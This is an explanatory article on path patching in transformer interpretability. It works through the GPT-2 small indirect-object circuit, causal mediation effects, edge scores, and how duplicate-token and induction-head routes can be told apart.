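# Path patching as a test of which internal route carries a model's computation

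## What is a route inside a transformer, and when do two routes carry the same content?

Path patching is an experimental technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. The experimenter changes the signal that one part of the network sends to another, holds the other connections fixed, and measures how much the output changes. So far the technique has mainly been used on transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. Often the experimenter already knows that some information about the input reaches a certain part of the model, and wants to know which route it took.

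### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. Inside the model each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers that at first encodes only the token and its place in the text. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers exchange information through it. After two layers the stream is

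h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂

where h₀ is the starting vector, Attn is the summed output of a layer's attention heads and MLP is the output of its multi-layer perceptron. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, this form omits layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream just before a component uses it.

An attention head moves information between token positions. It computes a query from the stream at the receiving position, and a key and a value from the stream at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head averages the values by these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at the receiving position. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the positions with large weights. They also say that components "read from" and "write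 to" the stream, which is shorthand for matrix multiplication and addition. An earlier component can change where a head attends by altering its queries or keys, or change what information it moves by altering its values. An MLP layer applies the same nonlinear function to the stream at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

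Whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it, so each component connects directly to every component after it. One can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and these connections as edges. The graph is dense: GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and each later head has three inputs, which makes 28,512 edges between heads alone, without counting token positions separately. A path is a chain of edges, either from an input token to the output or between two named components. A route is a path, or a set of paths, proposed to carry some piece of information.

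Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use an example small enough to write out in full. Two layer functions, f₀ and f₁, each add their output to the stream, so for an input x the network computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path: straight to the output, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, and through f₀ and then f₁. Simpler experiments run into trouble because f₀ lies on two of these paths.

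### Replacing a component's output

The standard test case is indirect object identification, a task described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues score the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves this score unchanged. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's average score is 3.56, which corresponds to about 35 times as much probability for the right name as for the wrong one. The right name gets the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

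Activation patching identifies which components the score depends on. It needs a clean input, such as the sentence above, and a replacement input that differs in the fact under study. The replacement could be the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as Alice, Bob and Charlie, so that no name repeats. The experimenter runs the model on both inputs and stores each component's output, called its activation. In a third run, the experimenter overwrites one component's output with the stored value from the other input, lets the model compute everything downstream as usual, and measures the logit difference. Noising puts replacement activations into a run on the clean input to test whether the behaviour breaks, while denoising puts clean activations into a run on the replacement input to test whether the behaviour comes back.

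Both versions change everything downstream of the component. In the small network, giving f₀ a replacement input x′ turns the output into

f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x′) + x

Two terms have changed, but the experimenter sees only their total. If the logit difference falls by 3, the direct path may account for the whole drop, or the path through f₁ may, or one path may have lowered it by 5 while the other raised it by 2. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two structures that this experiment cannot distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and boosts or dampens the result. Patching A looks the same in both cases, although only the second has a direct connection from A to the output.

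The effect of this distinction depends on the model and the task, but it can be large. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, the parts of the graph that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, on a task where the model must repeat a token from earlier in the text. They scored each circuit once with only its own edges intact, and once with all the outgoing edges of every component where one of those edges started. The second, looser rule raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a set of components can look like a good explanation because of edges outside the circuit.

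### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used an early form of path patching, along with other methods, to trace the name task to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Five groups of these heads do most of the computation. One group is called the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, here John.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Adds to the stream |
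|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | position of the first "John" |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | token after the first "John" | first "John" | a mark that the token before was "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | token after the first "John" | position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" | a signal against attending to "John" |
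| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" | the name "Mary" |

The last heads in the circuit, the name movers, copy whatever name they attend to. They favour "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads have changed their queries to lower the attention on the first "John". The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" rather than the first, so information about the first one's position must already be in the residual stream at the second.

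Two groups of heads feed the value input of the S-inhibition heads. The duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. The induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John". They do this because a previous token head has marked "went" as following "John", and an induction head's query at the second "John" matches that mark. From experiments with altered sentences, Wang and colleagues concluded that both groups send mainly the position of the first "John" and hardly any information about the name. They did not work out how the induction heads produce this signal, which is unusual for heads better known for predicting that a sequence will continue as it did the last time.

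So there are two routes from the first "John" to one receiver, and by this account they deliver the same content.

### Three senses of "same content"

That claim can mean more than one thing. The duplicate token heads add a vector a at the second "John", and the induction heads add a vector b there. Both vectors vary from sentence to sentence.

In the weakest sense, a and b have the same content if one can read the same fact from each. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding distinguishes the vehicle, which is the pattern of activations, from the information it bears about the input. Researchers usually detect that information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the fact from the vector. On Harding's definition, the activations bear information about a property if some probe predicts it on new examples with an average error below a set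 threshold. A low error sets a lower bound on the mutual information between the property and the activations, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. But the probe that succeeds on a may be quite different from the one that succeeds on b. Harding also stresses that a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, and the receiver may not decode it the way the probe does.

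In the strictest sense, two routes carry the same content if a = b on every input. Swapping one vector for the other would then change nothing downstream, because the stream is a sum. Training doesn't particularly push heads to meet this standard. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds or tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write the same fact in directions that do not overlap.

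The intermediate sense matters most for a circuit: a and b have the same effect on the receiver. An S-inhibition head multiplies the stream by its value matrix W. If Wa = Wb, and we again ignore the rescaling step, the head gets the same value from either route even though a and b differ, because W maps their difference to zero. This holds only for a given receiver and set of inputs. A head with a different W might respond to a and b quite differently.

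Two equal vectors are also the same in the other two senses, but readability guarantees very little. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with patching in a vision transformer that they had fine-tuned to count black shapes in an image. In the last layers, probes on the image patches that contained shapes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those positions no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but patching the activation of one shape from a two-shape image into the run on a one-shape image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. The pattern held across 20 image pairs. This is one small model on an artificial task, though earlier work on language found something similar. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed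 the information that probes had found and saw that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the information for the task. Successful probes on a and b would therefore leave open whether the S-inhibition heads use either signal.

### Why the route can matter when the content does not

Even when two routes carry the same content, it can matter which one the model uses. One reason is that "the same" usually means the same on the inputs someone tested, and the routes may differ on others.

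Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". Asked what Tim loves, a model could retrieve the item in the fourth clause, look up the item paired with "Tim", or follow a direct pointer to "tea". All three mechanisms give the right answer. To distinguish them, the researchers patched in activations from a second text, chosen so that each mechanism would pick a different item from the original list. In one Gemma model with 20 clauses, position governed the answer at the two ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the other mechanisms had much more influence. Someone who tested only lists of two or three clauses and concluded that the model retrieves by position would mispredict its behaviour on long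 ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested their circuit on new inputs. Because the circuit detects repeated names, they added a sentence that repeated Mary as well. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences and 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John instead. This prediction follows from the content (a name has occurred before), so it would hold whichever group of heads supplied that content. A prediction about the route has to involve something that only one route depends on. For example, damaging the previous token heads should disrupt the induction heads but not the duplicate token heads, so the drop in the model's performance should depend on which of the two it was using.

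A model's behaviour on ordinary inputs reveals little about which routes it uses. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small on the name task with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. They then looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from another prompt, made the model give that prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other models needed two. Knocking out heads can also activate routes that are normally idle. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying.

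Still, two different routes may do the same thing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small trained networks many different circuits reproduce the same behaviour perfectly. Similarly, Makou and colleagues found that in the Pythia models the circuits for rare and for common tokens had different edges, yet the edges peculiar to one group of tokens also worked for the other groups. The same procedure did detect a real split in small transformers that they had trained to follow two separate rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. In those models, the circuits differed both in their edges and in what they could do.

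## How does path patching change one connection and leave the others alone?

In the small network f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, activation patching changes the output of f₀ in both places where it appears. Path patching changes it in one place at a time. To test the connection from f₀ to f₁, the experimenter computes

f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x

and to test the connection from f₀ to the output,

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x′) + x

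If the score simply adds up the terms, these two runs show how much of the total drop belongs to each connection.

Changing a single connection is difficult in a transformer because all later components read the same residual stream, so the experimenter cannot alter it for only one of them. Path patching therefore uses two runs. In the first, the experimenter alters the stream and records what the receiver computes from it. In the second, the experimenter leaves the stream unaltered but replaces the receiver's result with the recorded one.

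### The four passes

Wang and colleagues describe path patching from a sender, which is always an attention head, to one or more receivers. Each receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

In this example, the sender is head 7.9, an S-inhibition head, and the receiver is the query at the last token of head 9.9, a name mover. Layer 8 is between them and contains two more S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10. A change in 7.9 could change their outputs, which could then affect 9.9, so the procedure has to exclude this indirect effect. The clean input is the sentence about Mary and John, and the replacement input is the same sentence with three unrelated names.

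1. Pass A runs the model on the replacement input and stores the output of every head.
2. Pass B does the same on the clean input.
3. Pass C runs the model on the clean input again. The experimenter overwrites the output of 7.9 with its value from pass A and freezes every other head at its value from pass B. The MLP layers and the layer normalisation recompute their outputs from the altered stream. When the computation reaches 9.9, the experimenter saves the query that 9.9 would have used.
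4. Pass D runs the model on the clean input once more, with nothing frozen. Head 7.9 produces its ordinary output. The experimenter makes a single change, which is to give 9.9 the query saved in pass C. Everything after 9.9 responds as it normally would, and the experimenter reads off the logit difference at the end of this pass.

The freezing in pass C cuts every path from 7.9 to 9.9 that goes through another head. It also stops later heads from responding to 9.9, so the logits from pass C cannot be used and the procedure needs pass D. Patching 7.9 itself in pass D would not work, because the change would then reach all later components.

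Wang and colleagues do not freeze the MLP layers, so a change in head 7.9 can reach head 9.9 through the MLP layers in between. The "direct" connection from 7.9 to 9.9 therefore includes every path between them that avoids other attention heads, and its score may partly reflect what those MLP layers do.

With several receivers, the experimenter saves a value for each in pass C and inserts all of them together in pass D. The result measures the combined effect of all the patched connections, but it omits some of the effects that receivers have on each other. For example, if the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0 are both receivers, the query of 10.0 keeps its saved value in pass D, even though 9.9 has changed what it writes to the residual stream that 10.0 reads.

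Wang and colleagues used this procedure to trace the name circuit backwards from the output. They first made the final state of the stream the receiver and tried every head as the sender, which left pass D only the last normalisation and the conversion to logits to compute. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference, which identified these heads as the name movers. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly raised it, and they called these two the negative name movers because both write against whichever name they attend to. Next they made the queries of the three name movers the receivers and tried all earlier heads as senders. Patching four of these heads noticeably lowered the logit difference, and they called these four the S-inhibition heads.

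### The edge score

Barez and colleagues write the result for an edge from component i to component j as

s(i→j) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with the signal on i→j replaced))

where f is the model, x the clean input and M a measure of performance such as the logit difference. If the clean logit difference is 3.5 and pass D gives 2.9, the edge scores 0.6. A positive score means that the signal on this edge, compared with the replacement signal, helps the right answer. A negative score means that it works against the right answer, as with the outputs of 10.7 and 11.10.

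Wang and colleagues average the score over more than 200 pairs of inputs. An edge that raises the logit difference in half the sentences and lowers it equally in the other half would average zero, as if it had no effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about this kind of cancellation and recommend measuring the size of the output change on each input, regardless of direction, and then averaging. That average doesn't show whether the edge helps or hurts.

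Researchers can also test a hypothesis by patching the paths that should not matter, instead of patching the suspected connection and checking whether the output gets worse. They list all the paths that are important under the hypothesis, give every other path the replacement input, and check whether the output stays the same. This requires control over whole paths from input to output, so they first rewrite the network to give each path its own copy of the input.

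The difference between an edge and a whole path matters for reading the score. In pass D the change to 9.9's query alters what 9.9 writes, and every later component may react to that. The score covers all of these reactions. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, point out that edge patching therefore measures a set of paths with an edge in common. Their own method follows one path to the end. At each component on the path they compute how its output would change if its input changed by the amount arriving from the previous step, and they pass only that difference to the next component. So for the path through b and then c, with x_b and x_c as the ordinary inputs, a change Δ entering b leaves c as

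f_c(x_c + f_b(x_b + Δ) − f_b(x_b)) − f_c(x_c)

The edge score is enough to test whether 9.9 uses what 7.9 sends it. It is too broad to test whether the information travels from 7.9 to 9.9 and then directly to the logits, because it would also count an effect of 9.9 on a head in layer 11.

### How this relates to direct and indirect effects

Statisticians faced the same problem long before transformers existed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, originally from 2001) gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill indirectly lowers that risk. A trial that compares women who take the pill with women who don't measures only the total effect.

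Pearl defines the natural direct effect as the change in the outcome when a woman takes the pill but her pregnancy status stays what it would have been without it. Pregnancy is here the mediator, the variable through which the indirect effect passes. The natural indirect effect is the change when she does not take the pill but her pregnancy status becomes what it would have been with it. Writing Y for the outcome, x for taking the pill, x* for not taking it and Z for the mediator:

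natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

Both require observing the same woman with and without the pill, which is impossible, but the equivalent can be done with a neural network. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this to study gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To divide this change between a neuron and the rest of the model, they ran the text with "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value, which gives the direct effect. They then ran the text with "nurse" while setting the neuron to its "man" value, which gives the indirect effect.

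Freezing the heads in pass C is the same operation as holding pregnancy fixed. The treatment is the change in head 7.9's output, the outcome is head 9.9's query, and the mediators are the heads in between, which keep the values they had before the change. The saved query shows the natural direct effect of 7.9 on it, and pass D measures how that effect changes the logits.

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on the starting point. The effect of head 9.9 on the logits is direct if we start from 9.9, but indirect if we start from the input sentence, because the input's effect passes through 9.9. This is why Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe replacing a whole component as measuring an indirect effect, although other authors speak of a head's direct effect on the logits. For path patching, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use another of Pearl's terms, the path-specific effect, which is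 the effect a cause transmits through a chosen set of connections.

Pearl notes that researchers often cannot estimate path-specific effects even under assumptions that suffice for direct and indirect ones. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) describe the obstacle as a variable that lies both on the path of interest and on a route around it. Head 7.9 is such a variable, since it feeds both 9.9 and other components that influence the answer. An ordinary experiment can set a variable to a new value, but it cannot send the new value to one downstream variable and the old value to the rest. Path patching does this by, in effect, giving 9.9 the replacement signal from 7.9 while everything else receives the clean one.

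The direct effect we measure also depends on the value at which we hold the mediators. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. The treatment appears to have no direct effect if we hold aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, but it has one if we hold aspirin at a normal dose. Similarly, an edge can score zero if the receiver would respond to the sender's change only when one of the frozen heads changed as well.

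The scores of separate edges do not have to add up to the total effect, because an attention head's output depends on attention weights multiplied by values. Suppose the weight and value for the right token are both 1, and the replacement input lowers both to 0. Patching only the edge that controls the weight lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does patching only the edge that controls the value. Patching both edges also lowers the output by 1, so the two separate scores sum to twice the total effect.

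Vaidvanathan and colleagues give the general rule. For a component and everything that bypasses it,

total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

where the pure effects come from changing one of the two while the other stays at its replacement value. In the example both pure effects are 0, since a product with one factor at 0 stays at 0, and the interaction is 1. Denoising a component measures its pure indirect effect. Noising it measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. The literature is confusing here because what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect of going from the replacement to the clean input is what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect, and they reserve "natural" for the noising result. The gap between the two can be large. In GPT-2 medium on the name task, the ranking of heads by noising and the ranking by denoising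 had a correlation of only 0.15.

They prove this for whole components, but the same arithmetic applies to an edge. Wang and colleagues' procedure uses noising, so its score includes any interaction between the sender's signal and the receiver's other inputs. A score of 0.6 out of 3.5 therefore does not mean that the edge carries 17% of the computation.

### Mediation or amplification?

The simplest use of the edge score is to distinguish what Heimersheim and Nanda call mediation, where A affects C only through B, from amplification, where A also affects C directly. For example, suppose A is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the replacement input.

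In the amplification model, B = 0.5A and C = A + B. On the clean input, A is 1, so B is 0.5 and C is 1.5. In the mediation model, B = 1.5A and C = B, so C is again 1.5. Activation patching sets A to 0 and recomputes B from it. C falls from 1.5 to 0 in both models, so the experiment cannot distinguish them.

Suppose we patch only the edge from A to C. In the amplification model, B stays frozen at 0.5, so C becomes 0 + 0.5 and the score is 1.0. In the mediation model, C gets no direct input from A, so it stays at 1.5 and the score is 0.

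Patching B alone does separate these two models, because it lowers C by 0.5 under amplification and by 1.5 under mediation. But this works only because A is B's only input. Suppose B in the amplification model also reads from an input D, which is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the replacement, so that B = 0.5A + D. Patching A still lowers C by 1.5, but patching B now lowers it by 1.5 too, as under mediation. The edge from A to C still scores 1.0. The model with D is the realistic one, since nearly every component in a transformer reads from many others.

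### Patching two whole components instead

Testing edges one by one takes a lot of computation. Brunello and colleagues count four forward passes per edge. An experimenter can store and reuse the results of passes A and B, but must run passes C and D separately for each edge. Testing the 28,512 edges between heads in GPT-2 small therefore takes about 57,000 passes for each pair of inputs.

Edge attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all edge scores from two forward passes and one backward pass, as Barez and colleagues explain. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the clean and replacement signals by the gradient, the rate at which the performance measure responds to a very small change in the signal. The estimate is exact if the model responds in proportion to the change. It can be badly wrong when a small change has little effect but a large one has a big effect,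 as when an attention head switches from one token to another.

Another shortcut does without edges. The experimenter patches two whole components, separately and together, and subtracts. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, propose this as a way to draw a graph of a model's causal connections. They run GPT-2 small on a replacement input and restore the clean state of the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. E(u) is the resulting rise in the logit of the right answer when they restore place u, and E(u,v) is the rise when they restore u and a later place v together. The weight of the connection from u to v is

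E(u,v) − E(u)

averaged over examples. They read a large positive weight as a sign that v mediates part of u's effect.

We can check this in the toy models, with A as u and B as v. Because these models are linear, restoring a component raises C by as much as damaging it lowers C, so the same numbers apply in both directions. In the last row, A and B each add their own signal to C and do not affect each other.

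| Model | A alone | B alone | A and B | Both minus A | Both minus B | Edge A→C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification: B = 0.5A, C = A + B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mediation: B = 1.5A, C = B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplification with a second input: B = 0.5A + D, C = A + B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Independent: B = D, C = A + B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

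The proposed weight, in the column "Both minus A", is 0 for the mediation model, where B carries all of A's effect, because restoring A already restores B. It is 1.0 for the independent model, even though B mediates nothing in that model. The weight measures what B contributes beyond what it received from A, which is close to the opposite of mediation, so a positive weight on its own doesn't justify drawing an arrow from u to v.

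In the experiment meant to validate their connections, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri use a different subtraction, E(u,v) − E(v), which is the effect of u when v is already restored. It matches the edge score from A to C in every row of the table, so it is a sensible measure of the part of u's effect that bypasses v. But this means that a small value, rather than a large one, suggests mediation, provided that u has an effect to begin with.

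The results are inconclusive. Measuring all 7,140 pairs of places for every prompt was impractical for a full study, so Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri selected 50 pairs whose patching effects rose and fell together across examples, and compared them with 50 random pairs and other groups. The new measure averaged 0.018 for the selected pairs and 0.073 for the random ones. That difference means little because the standard deviation among the random pairs was 0.716. They describe this measure as more variable than their others and leave a full test to later work.

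For linear models, the formula E(u) + E(v) − E(u,v) repairs the subtraction. It gives 0.5 for both amplification models, 1.5 for mediation and 0 for independent components, which in each case is the part of A's effect that passes through B. The formula fails when the receiver is not linear. Suppose that C is 1 if either A or B is 1, and that A and B are independent. Restoring A alone, B alone or both raises C by 1, so the formula gives 1, the same as for a perfect mediator. Patching the edge from A to B would give 0, because B takes no input from A.

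In a real model, restoring v controls for only one intermediary, and u may still act through dozens of others. Pass C freezes all the other heads at once, so any remaining effect cannot have reached the receiver through them.

The selected and random pairs did differ on a simpler measure, how much restoring u changes the activation at v. The average was 0.373 for the selected pairs and 0.122 for the random ones, so correlated patching effects are a reasonable way to choose which connections to test. A change at v shows that u influences v, but the influence may run through other components, and the model's answer may not depend on it.

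## Can it tell apart two groups of heads that send the same information to the same receiver?

In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the duplicate token heads and the induction heads both write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads read it there through their value inputs. Path patching can tell the two groups apart as senders because every head has its own edge to the receiver. It is harder to determine how much of the answer depends on each group and what each group sends.

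### How path patching found the two groups

Wang and colleagues first found the S-inhibition heads, which give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51. They then searched for the heads that bring the position of the first "John" to the second, patching into the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values separately. No head had a significant effect through the queries. The values mattered most. Some heads also had an effect through the keys, but the effect of the duplicate token heads was reversed there.

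The experiment on the values used one earlier head at a time, at the second "John", as the sender and the value inputs of all four S-inhibition heads together as the receivers. Patching head 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 or 6.9 clearly lowered the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues divided the four heads into two groups by their attention patterns, not by these scores. They then checked those patterns outside the name task, on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy.

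To find the heads that mark "went" as following "John", Wang and colleagues made the keys of the induction heads at "went" the receivers and again tried the earlier heads as senders. Two heads, 4.11 and 2.2, stood out, and on the random sequences these same two attended most strongly to the previous token. That gives the two routes:

- **Duplicate token route:** first "John" → 0.1 or 3.0, at the second "John" → values of the S-inhibition heads
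- **Induction route:** first "John" → 4.11 or 2.2, at "went" → keys of 5.5 or 6.9, at the second "John" → values of the S-inhibition heads

Two later papers support the induction route by other methods. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026, a different Wang) used only the model's weights to measure, for every pair of components, how well the directions one writes to line up with the directions the other reads from. The strongest links between heads revealed the known induction circuits, although Wang had not chosen any behaviour to look for. But weights alone show only which channels exist, not whether the model uses them on a given sentence.

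*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks the model's weights into many simple components and examines which make head 5.5 attend to "went". The two that contributed most were a query component that responds to names and a key component that responds to tokens that follow a name. Editing them removed the induction pattern entirely. The two descriptions are broader than the ones Wang and colleagues gave. In the example sentence, "and" also follows a name, so either the descriptions are too broad or other components make the head prefer "went".

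Both routes also appear in the task studied in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), where the model must give the colour of one object from a list of several. Path patching into the value inputs of a later group of heads, at the second mention of the object, again identified both duplicate token heads, such as 6.4, and induction heads, such as 9.3. The signal helps the model find what to copy in this task, whereas in the name task it helps the model avoid a name.

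All of these results are about groups of receivers. Wang and colleagues patched into four S-inhibition heads at once, so a high score for head 3.0 does not show which of the four use its signal. Later work has sometimes treated the circuit as if it specified connections between individual heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses the circuit to grade an algorithm that searches for important edges. Its list of correct edges joins every head in one group to every head in the next wherever the original diagram connects the two groups. With the MLP layers included, the list has 1,041 edges, most of which nobody had measured individually.

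### Why the other heads have to stay frozen

The duplicate token heads are in layers 0 and 3, and the induction heads are in layers 5 and 6. All of them write at the second "John". When the induction heads compute their queries there, the output of the duplicate token heads is already in the residual stream. Head 3.0 could therefore affect the S-inhibition heads directly or by changing where the induction heads attend. Patching the whole output of 3.0 would measure both effects together.

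Suppose the duplicate token route sends a signal D, the induction route sends a signal I, and the score is D + I. On the clean input, D is 2 and I is 1, and on the replacement input both are 0.

| What the experimenter changes | Score lost if the routes are independent | Score lost if I = 0.5D |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output of the duplicate token heads | 2 | 3 |
| Only their edge to the receiver | 2 | 2 |
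| Only the induction heads' edge to the receiver | 1 | 1 |

If the duplicate token heads feed the induction heads, patching the duplicate token heads' whole output attributes all 3 units to them, including the one that the induction heads deliver. Freezing the induction heads removes that unit, and the edge scores are then 2 and 1 in both cases. The difference between the first two rows measures the link from one route to the other.

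The knockout experiments of Wang and colleagues show how misleading whole-head results can be here. They ran the circuit on its own by setting every head outside it to its average value on sentences with three different names, and it scored about 3.10. Then they removed one group of heads at a time in the same way. For this test, the groups included three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have blurrier versions of the same attention patterns.

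| Heads removed from the circuit | Remaining logit difference | Drop from 3.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | 0.97 | 2.13 |
| Previous token heads (2.2, 4.11) | 1.31 | 1.79 |

The drops for the duplicate token heads and the induction heads add up to 4.63, one and a half times the circuit's whole score, so they cannot be the two routes' separate contributions. Removing the duplicate token heads may also disrupt the induction heads, or later heads may need both signals, so that losing either one causes most of the drop that losing both would. A knockout cannot distinguish these explanations, but path patching freezes the induction heads, so the first explanation cannot apply to its scores.

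Changing a signal for all later heads doesn't always affect the model's answer more than changing it for one receiver. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) compares the two in GPT-2 small on 256 name sentences. For each connection, the researchers isolated the small part of the sender's output that influences the receiver's attention. They removed it either from the sender's output, which changed the input to all later heads, or only from the receiver's input. Each kind of removal sometimes had the larger effect. The researchers suggest that receivers share some signals, and that other components sometimes modify a signal on its way.

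### Do the duplicate token heads feed the induction heads?

Wang and colleagues tested this link while checking whether GPT-2 small used a kind of induction, described in earlier research, that works through queries instead of keys. They patched from earlier heads into the induction heads' queries at the second "John" and found no significant effect on the logit difference. The duplicate token heads are among those earlier heads, so their signal to the induction heads does not seem to matter much for the answer.

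*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) gives a different impression using a newer method, which traces the model's computation backwards from a single ordinary run without patching anything. Starting from a chosen head, the method divides the credit for that head's output among earlier components in proportion to what each contributed to its queries, keys and values. On 100 name sentences, head 3.0 always appeared among the contributors to the induction heads' queries, and its median rank among heads outside layer 0 was first. Counting queries, keys and values together, it received 5.6% of the credit, compared with 2.9% for previous token head 4.11. On sentences where no name repeats, head 3.0's share fell to 0.5%.

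Head 3.0 contributes to the induction heads' queries, and it contributes much more when a name repeats. But even a large contribution may not change where those heads attend, because attention weights depend only on the differences between the positions' scores. If 3.0 raises every position's score by the same amount, the weights stay the same, even though the credit calculation counts the increase. Patching 3.0 alone into the queries of 5.5 or 6.9 and measuring how their output changes would settle the matter, but nobody has reported this result. The evidence so far favours two routes that affect the answer almost independently, and freezing keeps the edge scores separate either way.

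The two methods mostly agree on the routes. When Chen and colleagues started from the values of the S-inhibition heads and again left out layer 0, the duplicate token heads had a median rank of 1 and the induction heads had a median rank of 2. Each group appeared in at least 95% of cases. The credit for heads 3.0 and 5.5 also fell by more than 90% on sentences without a repeated name.

Head 0.1 is the exception. Its share of the credit into the S-inhibition heads was 10.8% on the name sentences and rose to 14.7% when no name repeated, so by this measure its contribution looks constant. But Wang and colleagues found a clear effect when they patched it. Path patching compares what a head sends on two inputs, so any part that is the same on both cancels out. A credit score for a single run includes that constant part, which can make it hard to see a smaller part that varies with the repeated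 name.

### What the two routes carry

An edge score shows that a signal matters, but not which fact about the sentence it conveys. To find out, Wang and colleagues used replacement sentences that changed only some of the facts. They started with the S-inhibition heads, whose output could help the name movers avoid "John" by conveying where the first "John" appears (the position signal) or which name to avoid (the token signal).

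They inverted the position signal by swapping the first two names, so that the first "John" stood where "Mary" had been. They made the token signal uninformative by replacing the names with random ones in the same places. They could also arrange the sentence so that the token signal pointed to "Mary" as the name to avoid. Combining these changes gave six datasets. They then patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each dataset into runs on the original sentences.

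They summarised the results with the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

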